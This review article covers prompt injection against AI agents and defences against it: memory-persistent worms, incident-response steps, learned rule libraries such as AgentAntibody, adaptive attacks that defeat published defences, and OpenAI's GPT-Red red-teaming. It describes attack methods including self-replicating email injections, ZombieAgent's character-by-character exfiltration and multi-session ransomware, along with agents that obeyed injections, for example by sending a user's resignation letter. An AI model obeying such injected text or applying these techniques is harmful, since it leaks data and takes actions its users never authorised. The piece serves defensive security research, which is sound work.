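Zha and Wang also designed a defence called RTW-A, which aims to stop saved text from restarting an attack. It forbids a sequence of three events: untrusted text enters a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or changing its memory. Ordinary permissions cannot single out this sequence because each event can be legitimate by itself.

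In the purchasing example, the runtime (the software that runs the agent) marks the session as contaminated when the agent opens the malicious invoice, because the model has now read outside text. The agent can still summarise the invoice, but the runtime blocks risky actions or requires a person to approve them, so the agent cannot forward the contracts by itself. The agent may also save an ordinary file, which is labelled as coming from a contaminated session. On Friday, the runtime blocks the model from reading that file while the agent has permission to send mail. Other programs can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code, because the file's text never reaches the model.

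Files that load automatically follow stricter rules. The agent cannot change its core instructions while it runs. Only an administrator can update them, through a separate trusted channel. New memories go into a holding area that does not load automatically, and the runtime accepts them only if they fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source and have limited scope, authority and lifetime. For example, an open-ended instruction about future payments fails the format check. The model can propose a memory, but it cannot approve one or remove a contamination label.

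Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the three-step sequence under this scheme. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every relevant read and action, that labels persist between sessions, that the system starts clean and that only something outside the model can clear a label. It also assumes that the runtime denies risky actions in a contaminated session. In practice, a person may approve them, and an attacker could deceive that person.

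They tested the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and ordinary work continued. They don't say how many trials they ran, and they are withholding the measurements of delay until disclosure is complete. The defence could be very inconvenient. For example, an agent that handles supplier mail reads outside text all day, so it would need approval for many of the replies and payments that make it useful.

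### Five assistants and one mailbox

Suppose five assistants, A to E, share a mailbox and all have the same malicious instruction in their start-up files. Each hour, the security team cleans and restarts one assistant. Every assistant still infected then posts a message containing the instruction, and every clean assistant reads the new messages. Assume each reading has a 50% chance of reinfecting a clean assistant.

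In the first hour, A reads four malicious messages, so its chance of staying clean is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The whole plan works only if the cleaned assistants get through 20 such readings (4 in the first hour, then 6, 6 and 4) without reinfection. The chance of that is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if only one reading in ten caused an infection, the plan would fail 88% of the time.

The team does better by stopping all five at once, cleaning their files and removing every malicious message from the mailbox before restarting them. Then no infected assistant can send the instruction again, and no old copy remains for them to read. If the team overlooks one message, all five will read it, and the chance that none becomes infected is only about 3%. An outside agent could still send the instruction again, so the assistants also need a fix that blocks it. Cleaning only some of the infected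 agents at a time can also fail in a large network. In Zhang and colleagues' model, cleaning half of them in each cycle does not end the outbreak if each agent has five contacts.

### The order of a restart

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells operators to stop the agent's gateway, restrict access, replace credentials, and review the logs, transcripts and recent settings. It has no step for checking AGENTS.md or the agent's memory, so an operator could follow every step and restart an agent that still carries the worm.

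1. Pause all agents that share a mailbox, memory, skill library or account with the compromised one. Disable their scheduled jobs and disconnect affected machines from the network.

2. Copy the memory, configuration files, transcripts and tool logs before changing them. If malware may have run on a machine, copy its disk as well.

3. Revoke and reissue every credential that the agents could reach, using a clean machine. This should normally happen quickly, because an attacker can keep using a stolen credential while responders collect evidence. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware of May 2026 is a reason to check for traps first. As Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains, it checked a stolen token every minute and deleted the user's files if someone had revoked it. Infinum, a software company, told its engineers not to revoke anything until it had scanned their machines. It planned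 to isolate and copy any infected machine before replacing credentials, but found none, so it never had to test that part of the plan.

4. Rebuild the agents from versions that predate the attack. Microsoft advises clearing package caches and rebuilding shared machine images too, since a new system can inherit the infection from either.

5. Restore memory selectively, starting with entries whose provenance is known and trusted. Keep doubtful entries outside the agent's reach until a person has reviewed them.

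6. Replay the original attack on an isolated copy with dummy credentials. Repeat it many times, because an attack that still works one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. The test should include restarts and ordinary later tasks such as sending an email, which *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives as an example of a request that can retrieve a poisoned memory.

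7. Return permissions in stages, beginning with read-only access. On one of Zha and Wang's frameworks, the worm could persist but not spread when messaging was off. Restoring file access before messaging therefore gives responders a chance to spot unexpected changes before an infected agent can contact others.

Cleaning the agents does not reverse payments or recall messages they have already sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems, and says that undoing effects outside the system is rarer still. Most of the systems surveyed cannot trace which actions resulted from a bad memory. For the purchasing agent, someone would have to review every payment and message sent since the malicious invoice arrived, and ask the banks and recipients to reverse what they can.

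## How can one attack be turned into a defence against similar ones?

Once the purchasing agent is clean, the company still has a copy of the malicious invoice, but blocking its exact wording does little against variants. In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a defence that learns from each attack, then tested a cut-down version that remembered only the attacks' exact text. On one benchmark, all 160 attacks got past the cut-down version, while 2.5% got past the full one. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injections against agents that handle mail, travel and banking, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) was 10.4% with the cut-down version and 3.8% with the full one.

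A useful defence has to store what similar attacks have in common. Several methods do this without retraining the agent's model. Some train a separate filter, while others write security rules, which are stored descriptions of an attack pattern and how an agent should respond to it. A company can use most of these methods even if it cannot modify the model its agent runs on.

### Learning from one example

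Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the idea in *Rapid Response*. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, not the sender of an email that an agent reads, but in both cases defenders have to deal with variants of an attack. Attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed, watching for them and adapting quickly.

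Researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style and changing the harmful request. The best defence used the imitations to fine-tune (train further) a small model that screens prompts before the main model receives them. It reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks succeeded against this filter, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on them.

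In another of the defences, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the examples and their imitations. These patterns cut the success of same-kind attacks more than 15-fold. However, a pattern still depends on wording even when it covers many variants, and these patterns lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the fine-tuned filter did.

The approach assumes that someone can recognise a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues also warn that it suits cases where a single failure does little harm, which is a serious limit for agents. If the first malicious invoice leads to a large payment, learning from it can protect only later payments. Anthropic nonetheless uses the method in some of its production safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison*, a study of how attackers can poison the filter's training data.

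### How AgentAntibody handles an email

AgentAntibody applies the idea to prompt injection without any training. It keeps a library of security rules, which Weng and colleagues call antibodies, and a small language model applies and updates them.

In their worked example, a user has told an agent to handle incoming requests for the third-quarter financial report. Someone outside the company emails to ask for the report, saying they need it to complete a review. The email contains no order to ignore the user, and the task seems to require sending the report. Sending it would be wrong only because this user expects to confirm before internal financial material leaves the company, which the task doesn't mention.

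The system begins by picking out every passage in the email that could influence the agent, whether or not it looks harmful. It describes each passage in three parts:

- **Intent:** get the agent to disclose internal financial material.
- **Mechanism:** an outside requester presents the disclosure as a routine request.
- **Effect on the goal:** the disclosure advances the user's task, but exploits its silence about who may receive the report.

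Names and addresses go into a separate record for this task only.

Next, the system looks for stored rules with a similar description. Each rule also has positive conditions, which are signs that the pattern is harmful, and exclusions, which mark cases the rule should leave alone. The relevant rule here has two positive conditions: the material is not public and would leave its trusted circle, and the user's current instruction does not authorise that. It does not apply if the user has explicitly authorised the disclosure or if the recipient is a verified insider. The system then calculates a confidence score:

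C = G × (i + m + g) / 3

The letters i, m and g are scores from 0 to 1 for how well the rule's intent, mechanism and effect on the goal fit the passage. G is 0 if any exclusion holds. Otherwise it is the share of positive conditions that hold, or 1 if the rule has none. The rule applies when C reaches the rule's threshold. In the example, i, m and g are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00. Both conditions hold and no exclusion does, so G is 1 and C is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75. If only one condition had been established, C would have been 0.46 and the email would have passed. The user's authorisation would have counted as an exclusion and made C 0, however closely the email resembled an attack.

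A match triggers the response stored with the rule. In this case the agent finds the report, holds back the email and asks the user whether to share it. Other rules might remove a passage or forbid one recipient. These narrow responses let the agent continue with the rest of its task. When Weng and colleagues made the system abandon the whole task after any match, the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed under attack fell from 57.5% to 13.8%.

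Afterwards, the user can mark an action as a successful attack or a false alarm. If an attack succeeded and no rule matched, the system writes a new rule from the three-part description. If a rule matched but failed to stop the attack, the system strengthens the response first and may lower the threshold slightly. After a false alarm, it adds an exclusion, narrows the description or raises the threshold. If the user doesn't comment on a block, the system treats it as weak evidence and leaves the response and threshold alone, because otherwise its own unconfirmed blocks could make it steadily stricter.

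Before saving a change, the system strips names, addresses and document titles from the part of the rule that recognises attacks, then checks that the rule still works on a paraphrase. It also replays the event that prompted the change. A new rule must catch the attack that got through, and a corrected one must allow the request it wrongly blocked. If any check fails, the library stays as it was.

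### What it achieved

Weng and colleagues tested nine agents on 80 attacks each, starting with an empty library of rules and scoring each attack before the system could learn from it. The cumulative attack success rate, averaged over three benchmarks, fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. On average, fewer than two of the first five attacks succeeded, and about three of the remaining 75. The libraries held an average of only 2.44 rules by then, so the system was reusing general rules rather than memorising each attack.

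The other defences in the comparison often stopped more attacks, but agents using them completed less useful work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, a defence called MELON let through 0.4% of attacks when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, while AgentAntibody let through 11.7%. But agents using MELON completed 11.6% of their legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 42.8% for AgentAntibody. In some settings, the success rate of attacks against AgentAntibody also levelled off well above zero as it learned. With Gemini-3.1-Flash on AgentDyn, 12% of the last 50 attacks still succeeded.

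AgentAntibody had its largest lead on LatentBoundaryBench, which Weng and colleagues built themselves from cases like the report request. Three of the four rival defences stopped few or none of these attacks, and MELON stopped nearly all of the legitimate work as well. The rivals were unlikely to do well because they receive no feedback and so cannot learn a preference that the user has never stated. The result therefore supports using feedback more strongly than it supports AgentAntibody's way of storing it.

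### From a malicious invoice to a stored rule

Suppose the purchasing company had been using such a system when the malicious invoice arrived. The agent forwarded the supplier contracts, and the next day an employee marked that action as an attack. The new rule might look like this:

- **Intent:** send confidential business documents to a new recipient.
- **Mechanism:** text in incoming material presents the transfer as part of handling it.
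- **Effect on the goal:** the transfer appears to help with the task, but nobody asked for it.
- **Positive conditions:** the documents are not public, and the recipient is not on the approved contact list.
- **Exclusion:** an employee has asked for this transfer to this recipient.
- **Response:** finish the rest of the task, hold the message and ask an employee.

A week later the attacker sends a calendar invitation, suggesting that the compliance partner should have the current agreements to keep the renewal on schedule, and gives an address. The invitation has almost no words in common with the invoice. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and both conditions hold, C is 0.87. This is above a threshold of 0.75, so the agent holds the message.

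The same day, the company's new lawyers write to ask for the contracts, and an employee tells the agent to send them. The lawyers' email looks much like the attack, with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. But the employee's request meets the exclusion, so C is 0 and the agent sends the contracts.

The weak point is how the system establishes those facts. The contact list and the employee's instruction have to come from a source that neither the agent nor incoming mail can alter. In LatentBoundaryBench, trusted software supplies such facts, and a company would have to build the equivalent. Even then, an attacker who had taken over a listed supplier's mailbox would fail one positive condition, which would halve the score and probably let the message through.

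### Keeping the incident as a test

Teams rerun a regression test after every change to check that an old fault has not come back. AgentAntibody's replay is a small test of this kind, but it covers only the event behind the latest change. Suppose an employee reports a false alarm and the system raises the threshold of the contracts rule from 0.75 to 0.90. The change passes its replay because the rule now lets the harmless request through, but the rule also lets through the calendar invitation, which scored 0.87.

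To catch this, the company would keep the invoice, the invitation and the lawyers' request as a permanent test, and rerun it whenever the rules, the model or the tools change. The lawyers' request is as important as the attacks, because without it a rule that blocked all outgoing mail would pass. The test should check whether the contracts left the company, since an agent can act safely without any rule matching, and can still act unsafely after a match. The company should store the originals somewhere the agent doesn't read in its normal work, because reading them could trigger the attacks again.

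Imitations like those in the Rapid Response study can extend the test to wordings that no attacker has tried yet. Some of them must be kept out of the material used to train the defence, because success on familiar examples would be little evidence of success on new ones. Peng and colleagues used separate harmful requests for training and testing for this reason. Together with the standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks that Meghnagi and colleagues recommend, these imitations give a team some protection against weakening the defence through its own later changes, even after the people who handled the incident have moved on.

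### Self-Evolving Defense, where a model does the judging

AgentAntibody learns most from users who report what went wrong. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the user with a judge, a language model that reads the full record of a task once the agent has finished.

If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, it records the harm, how the failure happened and the passage that proves it. Another call to a language model turns this record into one or more rules, each with a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses. An organising step then compares each new rule with the most similar ones in the library. It can merge duplicates, place a general rule above a specific one, or group related rules under a new general rule. The general rules also apply on their own, so they may catch a variant of the attack that no specific rule covers.

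Before the next task, the system retrieves the three rules most similar to the user's request, along with the general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's standing instructions. Relying on the request is a drawback for prompt injection, because the agent hasn't yet opened the malicious email. If an employee asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the system has to find the rule about forwarding contracts from that request alone.

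It still worked well on AgentDojo. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cut the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%. DRIFT, the best of four other defences, cut it to 3.7%. Agents completed 87.9% of their tasks under attack, up from 44.4%, and the share they completed without attacks did not change.

Other defences did better than Self-Evolving Defense on several measures. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests in several steps, 6.2% of attacks succeeded against Self-Evolving Defense, 3.0% against Llama Guard 3 and 1.6% against SafeHarbor. DRIFT left fewer security flaws in code that agents wrote under attack (1.5%, compared with 2.9% for Self-Evolving Defense). Agents with DRIFT also completed 76.7% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, while those with Self-Evolving Defense completed 63.1%, slightly fewer than with no defence. In a further set of simulated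 business and coding jobs, malicious users of the DeepSeek agent still succeeded in 22% to 31% of attempts.

Le and colleagues also used two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which rewrite their prompts after seeing how the defended agent responds. Fixed defences often look strong until an attacker adapts to them. Both attacks are jailbreaks, so the results do not measure resistance to prompt injection.

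| Model and attack | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

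Self-Evolving Defense came first in every row, but its lead was large mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest model to attack. On Kimi K3, it was only two to three percentage points ahead of SafeHarbor. Attacks that still succeeded against Self-Evolving Defense also took more attempts. In one run with AutoDAN-Turbo on the DeepSeek model, the median was 11.5 attempts, up from 3 with no defence.

Results on the same model also suggest that general rules work better than literal memories. Storing successful attacks and recalling them in later tasks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Distilling the attacks into rules lowered it to 28%, and organising the rules lowered it to 18%.

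### Other ways to remember an attack

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that stores a jailbreak's method but not its topic. In one case, a prompt asks for a story whose characters invent further stories, with instructions for hacking hidden in the innermost one. After the model complies, the system writes a rule against nested role-play that asks for harmful instructions. The rule then stops a similarly structured prompt about firearms. Across four kinds of jailbreak and three models, attack success rates fell from 5–58% to 3.5% or less.

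The defence also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. On a test set that included innocent phrases such as "kill a process", a model refused 3.6% of prompts with an empty memory and 9.6% with rules from all four kinds of jailbreak. Hu and Hooi blame the classifier that labels the prompts, not the growing memory, but users would notice the extra refusals either way. Rules of this type also work only if the attack is disguised in a way they can detect. The polite request for a financial report has no disguise, so a rule about attack methods would probably miss it.

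*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps collections of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and examples of what models produce when a jailbreak works. It updates these collections from the web and from its own mistakes. When its check on incoming prompts misses a jailbreak but its check on the model's response catches it, the system adds the prompt to its collection. When it started with empty collections and used only this feedback, the share of jailbreaks it caught at the input rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 prompts.

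The system quickly learned attacks that follow a fixed template. It did much worse on attacks that repeatedly rewrite a prompt, as an adaptive attacker would. Once its collections were filled, it caught 93% to 94% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. It was protecting ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are all old and were chosen for their weak safeguards, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it would protect a current model.

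As a model processes a prompt, it produces internal numerical values called activations. MAAG compares these, rather than the prompt's text, with stored activations from past attacks and harmless prompts. Two agents then draft and review a response to check the result. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reports a headline accuracy of 98%, but the averages for the five models tested range from 74% to 94%. On three of those models, MAAG caught less than a third of harmful requests in Zulu. MAAG also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

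### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

All these systems depend on a person or program recognising a successful attack. In the AgentAntibody tests, the benchmark's scoring program stood in for the user and gave correct labels immediately after the action, up to ten for successful attacks and ten for false alarms per agent. It is encouraging that so few labels were enough, but employees are slower and less reliable than a scoring program, and some never find out that an attack succeeded. The purchasing company might learn about the stolen contracts weeks later, and until then nothing would prompt the system to write a rule.

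A model can judge every task at once, but it makes mistakes. In Self-Evolving Defense, the judge is a separate call to the same model that runs the agent, so a text that deceives the agent may deceive the judge too. Le and colleagues did not test whether a better judge would help. They found that the judge marked some harmless tasks as harmful because they included a step that looks bad in isolation, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks.

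These errors are a concern once a defence is in use, because no outside grader exists and a judge's mistake becomes a lasting rule. They do not mean the reported attack success rates are wrong, since each benchmark's own grader scored the results. Hu and Hooi likewise used one model to trigger learning and another to measure success.

Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on jailbreaks known to have produced harmful responses. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The system would therefore have learned nothing from about five out of six attacks that the input check missed.

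Harm done by agents is easier to verify than harm done by chatbots because much of it leaves a record. For example, a mail server's log shows whether contracts went to an unknown address, without a model having to judge. A careful operator would use such records first, let a model propose labels for the unclear cases, and have a person confirm any label that would create or weaken a rule. This would be slower than automatic learning but would make it harder for an attacker to plant a bad rule.

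### Do the rules work for anyone else?

Some of what AgentAntibody learns reflects one user's preferences. The purchasing company's rule, for example, would hinder a law firm whose agent routinely sends contracts to outside parties. General rules written by people who don't know the user can still help. In one test setup, three volunteers who had not seen the attacks each wrote three starting rules for every agent. These rules lowered the cumulative attack success rate after 80 attacks from 6.1% to 2.0%. On AgentDyn, however, they also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by agents running on GPT-5.4-mini from 60% to 42%.

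There is less evidence about moving rules between models. Plain-language rules can be copied to any agent, whereas MAAG's activations are specific to one model, so a company that changed models would have to collect them again. However, Weng and colleagues gave each agent and each model a separate memory, and Self-Evolving Defense started every benchmark with an empty library, so neither study shows that rules learned on one model protect another. GuardrailAgent comes closer, since knowledge drawn from public jailbreak collections and research papers protected three different models about equally well.

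Le and colleagues tested whether rules last by stopping their system from learning after 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming continued to attack an agent running on GLM-5.2. The cumulative attack success rate was 13.4%, compared with 23.4% for an undefended agent and 9.4% for one that kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore remained without further updates, although the later attacks came from the same attacker and the same benchmark.

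None of these experiments tested rules that one organisation had learned from real incidents on another organisation's agents. Some parts of a rule would probably transfer better than others. The intent and mechanism describe the attacker and may be much the same everywhere. The exclusions and the response describe how a particular company works, so a second company would have to write its own and test them on its ordinary mail before relying on the rule.

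## When should the fix go into the model, and when into the system around it?

Learned rules such as AgentAntibody's work alongside an unchanged model. For a more lasting fix, the company that trained the model can retrain it, or a classifier that screens its input, on known attacks. The purchasing agent would then read the malicious invoice but ignore the instructions in it. Alternatively, whoever builds or runs the agent can change its tools, permissions and network access so that a successful attack does less harm. The agent might then still try to forward the contracts, but the software would block it from sending them.

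### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to choose replacement words. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. In the third, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was a competition for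 human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
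| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 95% |

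The figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but some defences clearly made little difference. The search attack needed a median of 13 tries to deceive an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 14 with Spotlighting. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a step that the user's own task required, so repeating the user's request did not help. Others read like routine office notes, so a filter could hardly block them without also blocking real notes.

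MELON had looked especially strong in the AgentAntibody comparison. On a different model, Nasr and colleagues got past it in 76% of cases without using knowledge of how it works. Given a description of the method, the attacker found text that behaved differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

These attackers had unusual help. They had generous computing budgets, and some saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas an attacker who emails invoices to a company may get no reply. However, an attacker can buy a widely sold product and rehearse against a private copy. The human competitors could watch the agent's actions but didn't know which defence they faced. At least one of them still succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, which succeeded in 69%. The results therefore seem a fair guide to defences in popular products,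 but may be too pessimistic about a company's private ones.

They also limit what a vendor can mean by saying that it has fixed an attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. A useful claim would therefore state who attacked the repaired system, how many attempts they had and what they knew about the repair. For example, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted all of the standard attacks in the test, yet the search attack beat it in 75% of scenarios.

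### Searching for attacks and training against them

The three defences in the table that retrain a model used attacks generated in advance. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image recognition had already shown that training on such attacks generalises badly, and that training works better when it keeps generating new attacks against the current model. OpenAI has built a process that does this.

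OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for prompt injections against its browser agent, which can read pages and click and type as the user would. A language model trained by reinforcement learning drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacking model revises its draft and tries again several times before settling on a final version.

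In one attack found this way, an email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this, concentrating on those that currently work, and in December 2025 it released a retrained version to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The process can also start from a real incident, with staff imitating the outside attackers' techniques and searching for related ones.

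By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger attacking model, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training it together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the second condition, a defender could succeed by refusing to do anything. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could alter, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as success. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

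OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in scenarios it had not trained on, using a copy of a public competition. It found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

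OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, but does not give the public access to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections (usually defined as those in the user's own message) a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that had success rates as high as 95% or more against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also checked general abilities and unnecessary refusals, and found no loss of capability.

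GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which is a large improvement. But it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure may be a weaker guide to how it would handle attackers who use other methods. Indirect injections, like the one in the invoice, are also still harder to resist. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a later model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If real emails were as effective as those in the test, an attacker who sent one to 10,000 agents could expect about 290 to obey.

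### Injections that copy themselves

On 27 June 2026, GPT-Red found injections that make an agent reproduce the attack in its own output. OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In training, OpenAI had rewarded the attacking model for making an agent both perform an unwanted task and repeat the injection where others could read it.

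The simplest case began with an email from a personal trainer's assistant, quoted in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The email asked for a reply in Spanish with the whole original message quoted at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent complied, so its reply carried the same instructions to the next reader. In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a chain of Slack messages led an agent to repost the injection.

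All of this happened in simulated tools, and the published examples show one agent copying the text but not a second agent passing it on. The worm experiments on OpenClaw had already shown longer chains. The new part of OpenAI's finding is that a worm can look like an ordinary request. A rule against quoting would be a nuisance because many mail programs quote the original message by default.

OpenAI responded by making self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals, so that future models will face such attacks in training. It expects this to make those models more resistant, but has not yet reported by how much. Cross lists controls that don't depend on the model's resistance, including human approval for bulk messages and format checks on anything one agent passes to another. An operator could add these without waiting for a new model.

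### How newer models have fared

Models have become much harder for people to deceive. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

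Automated attackers have improved as well. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined why earlier methods for training attackers scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. An attacking model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. When they trained a small open-weight model against a series of increasingly resistant targets, it found a working injection within ten tries in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which was not a target in training. The earlier 0% scores reflected weak attackers, but a vendor could easily have taken them as proof of a fix.

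Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models using teams of attacking agents that share notes and leaderboards and save successful strategies for later searches. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to trigger a random, harmless tool call, such as recording someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. This makes the test stricter than most, because a model can't pass merely by recognising that an action is dangerous. Some attacks succeeded against even the most robust models, and every model became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The researchers switched off the defences that surround Gemini in products, so their results concern the model alone.

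The separate defences remain weak too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of them against fixed and adaptive attacks, using an agent run by a small model. The highest success rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The paper attributes this weakness to defences that judge each incoming text by itself without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task. It also finds that adversarial training fails when its examples cover too few attack strategies.

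Retraining seems well worth doing because it has made attacks rarer and harder to carry out. But the evidence does not support relying on it when a single failure would do serious harm. OpenAI itself says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Developers can also change the system around the model, on the assumption that some attacks will deceive it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits what the worker can give away. Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires.

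In the vending machine attack, such a limit stopped GPT-Red from cutting the price below $0.50, even though the model had been thoroughly deceived. A minimum close to what each item had cost would have prevented most of the loss on the sale, whatever the attacker wrote.

Access can also vary by task. OpenAI recommends using Atlas without logging in to websites unless the task requires it, since an agent that isn't logged in to the user's mailbox cannot send mail from it. Narrow requests also help, because an agent told to list unpaid invoices has less reason to act on an email than one told to read the inbox and do whatever is needed. However, the narrower wording does not remove any of the agent's permissions.

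For actions that an agent does need, the software can ask a person for approval first. Atlas is designed to do this before completing a purchase or sending an email, which would give a careful user a chance to notice a resignation letter. This only works if people read the requests, and they may stop after seeing many harmless ones. It can also miss harm that builds up in small steps. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each in a separate session. Each step is routine by itself, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

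Limits on where an agent can send data need to cover the whole route, because attackers can work around a limit on one way of using it. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how OpenAI blocked an attack called ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. The security firm Radware then got past the block with ZombieAgent, which gave the agent a ready-made address for each letter and digit, so it could leak text one character at a time without changing an address. OpenAI next stopped the agent from opening links in emails unless the user had supplied them or they appeared in a well-known public index. Because this rule restricts the destination, encoding the data differently is no longer enough to get around it.

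### Separating the plan from the data

Some agents must read untrusted text and also take consequential actions. For these agents, CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates deciding what to do from reading the text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check the data against a security policy before each tool call.

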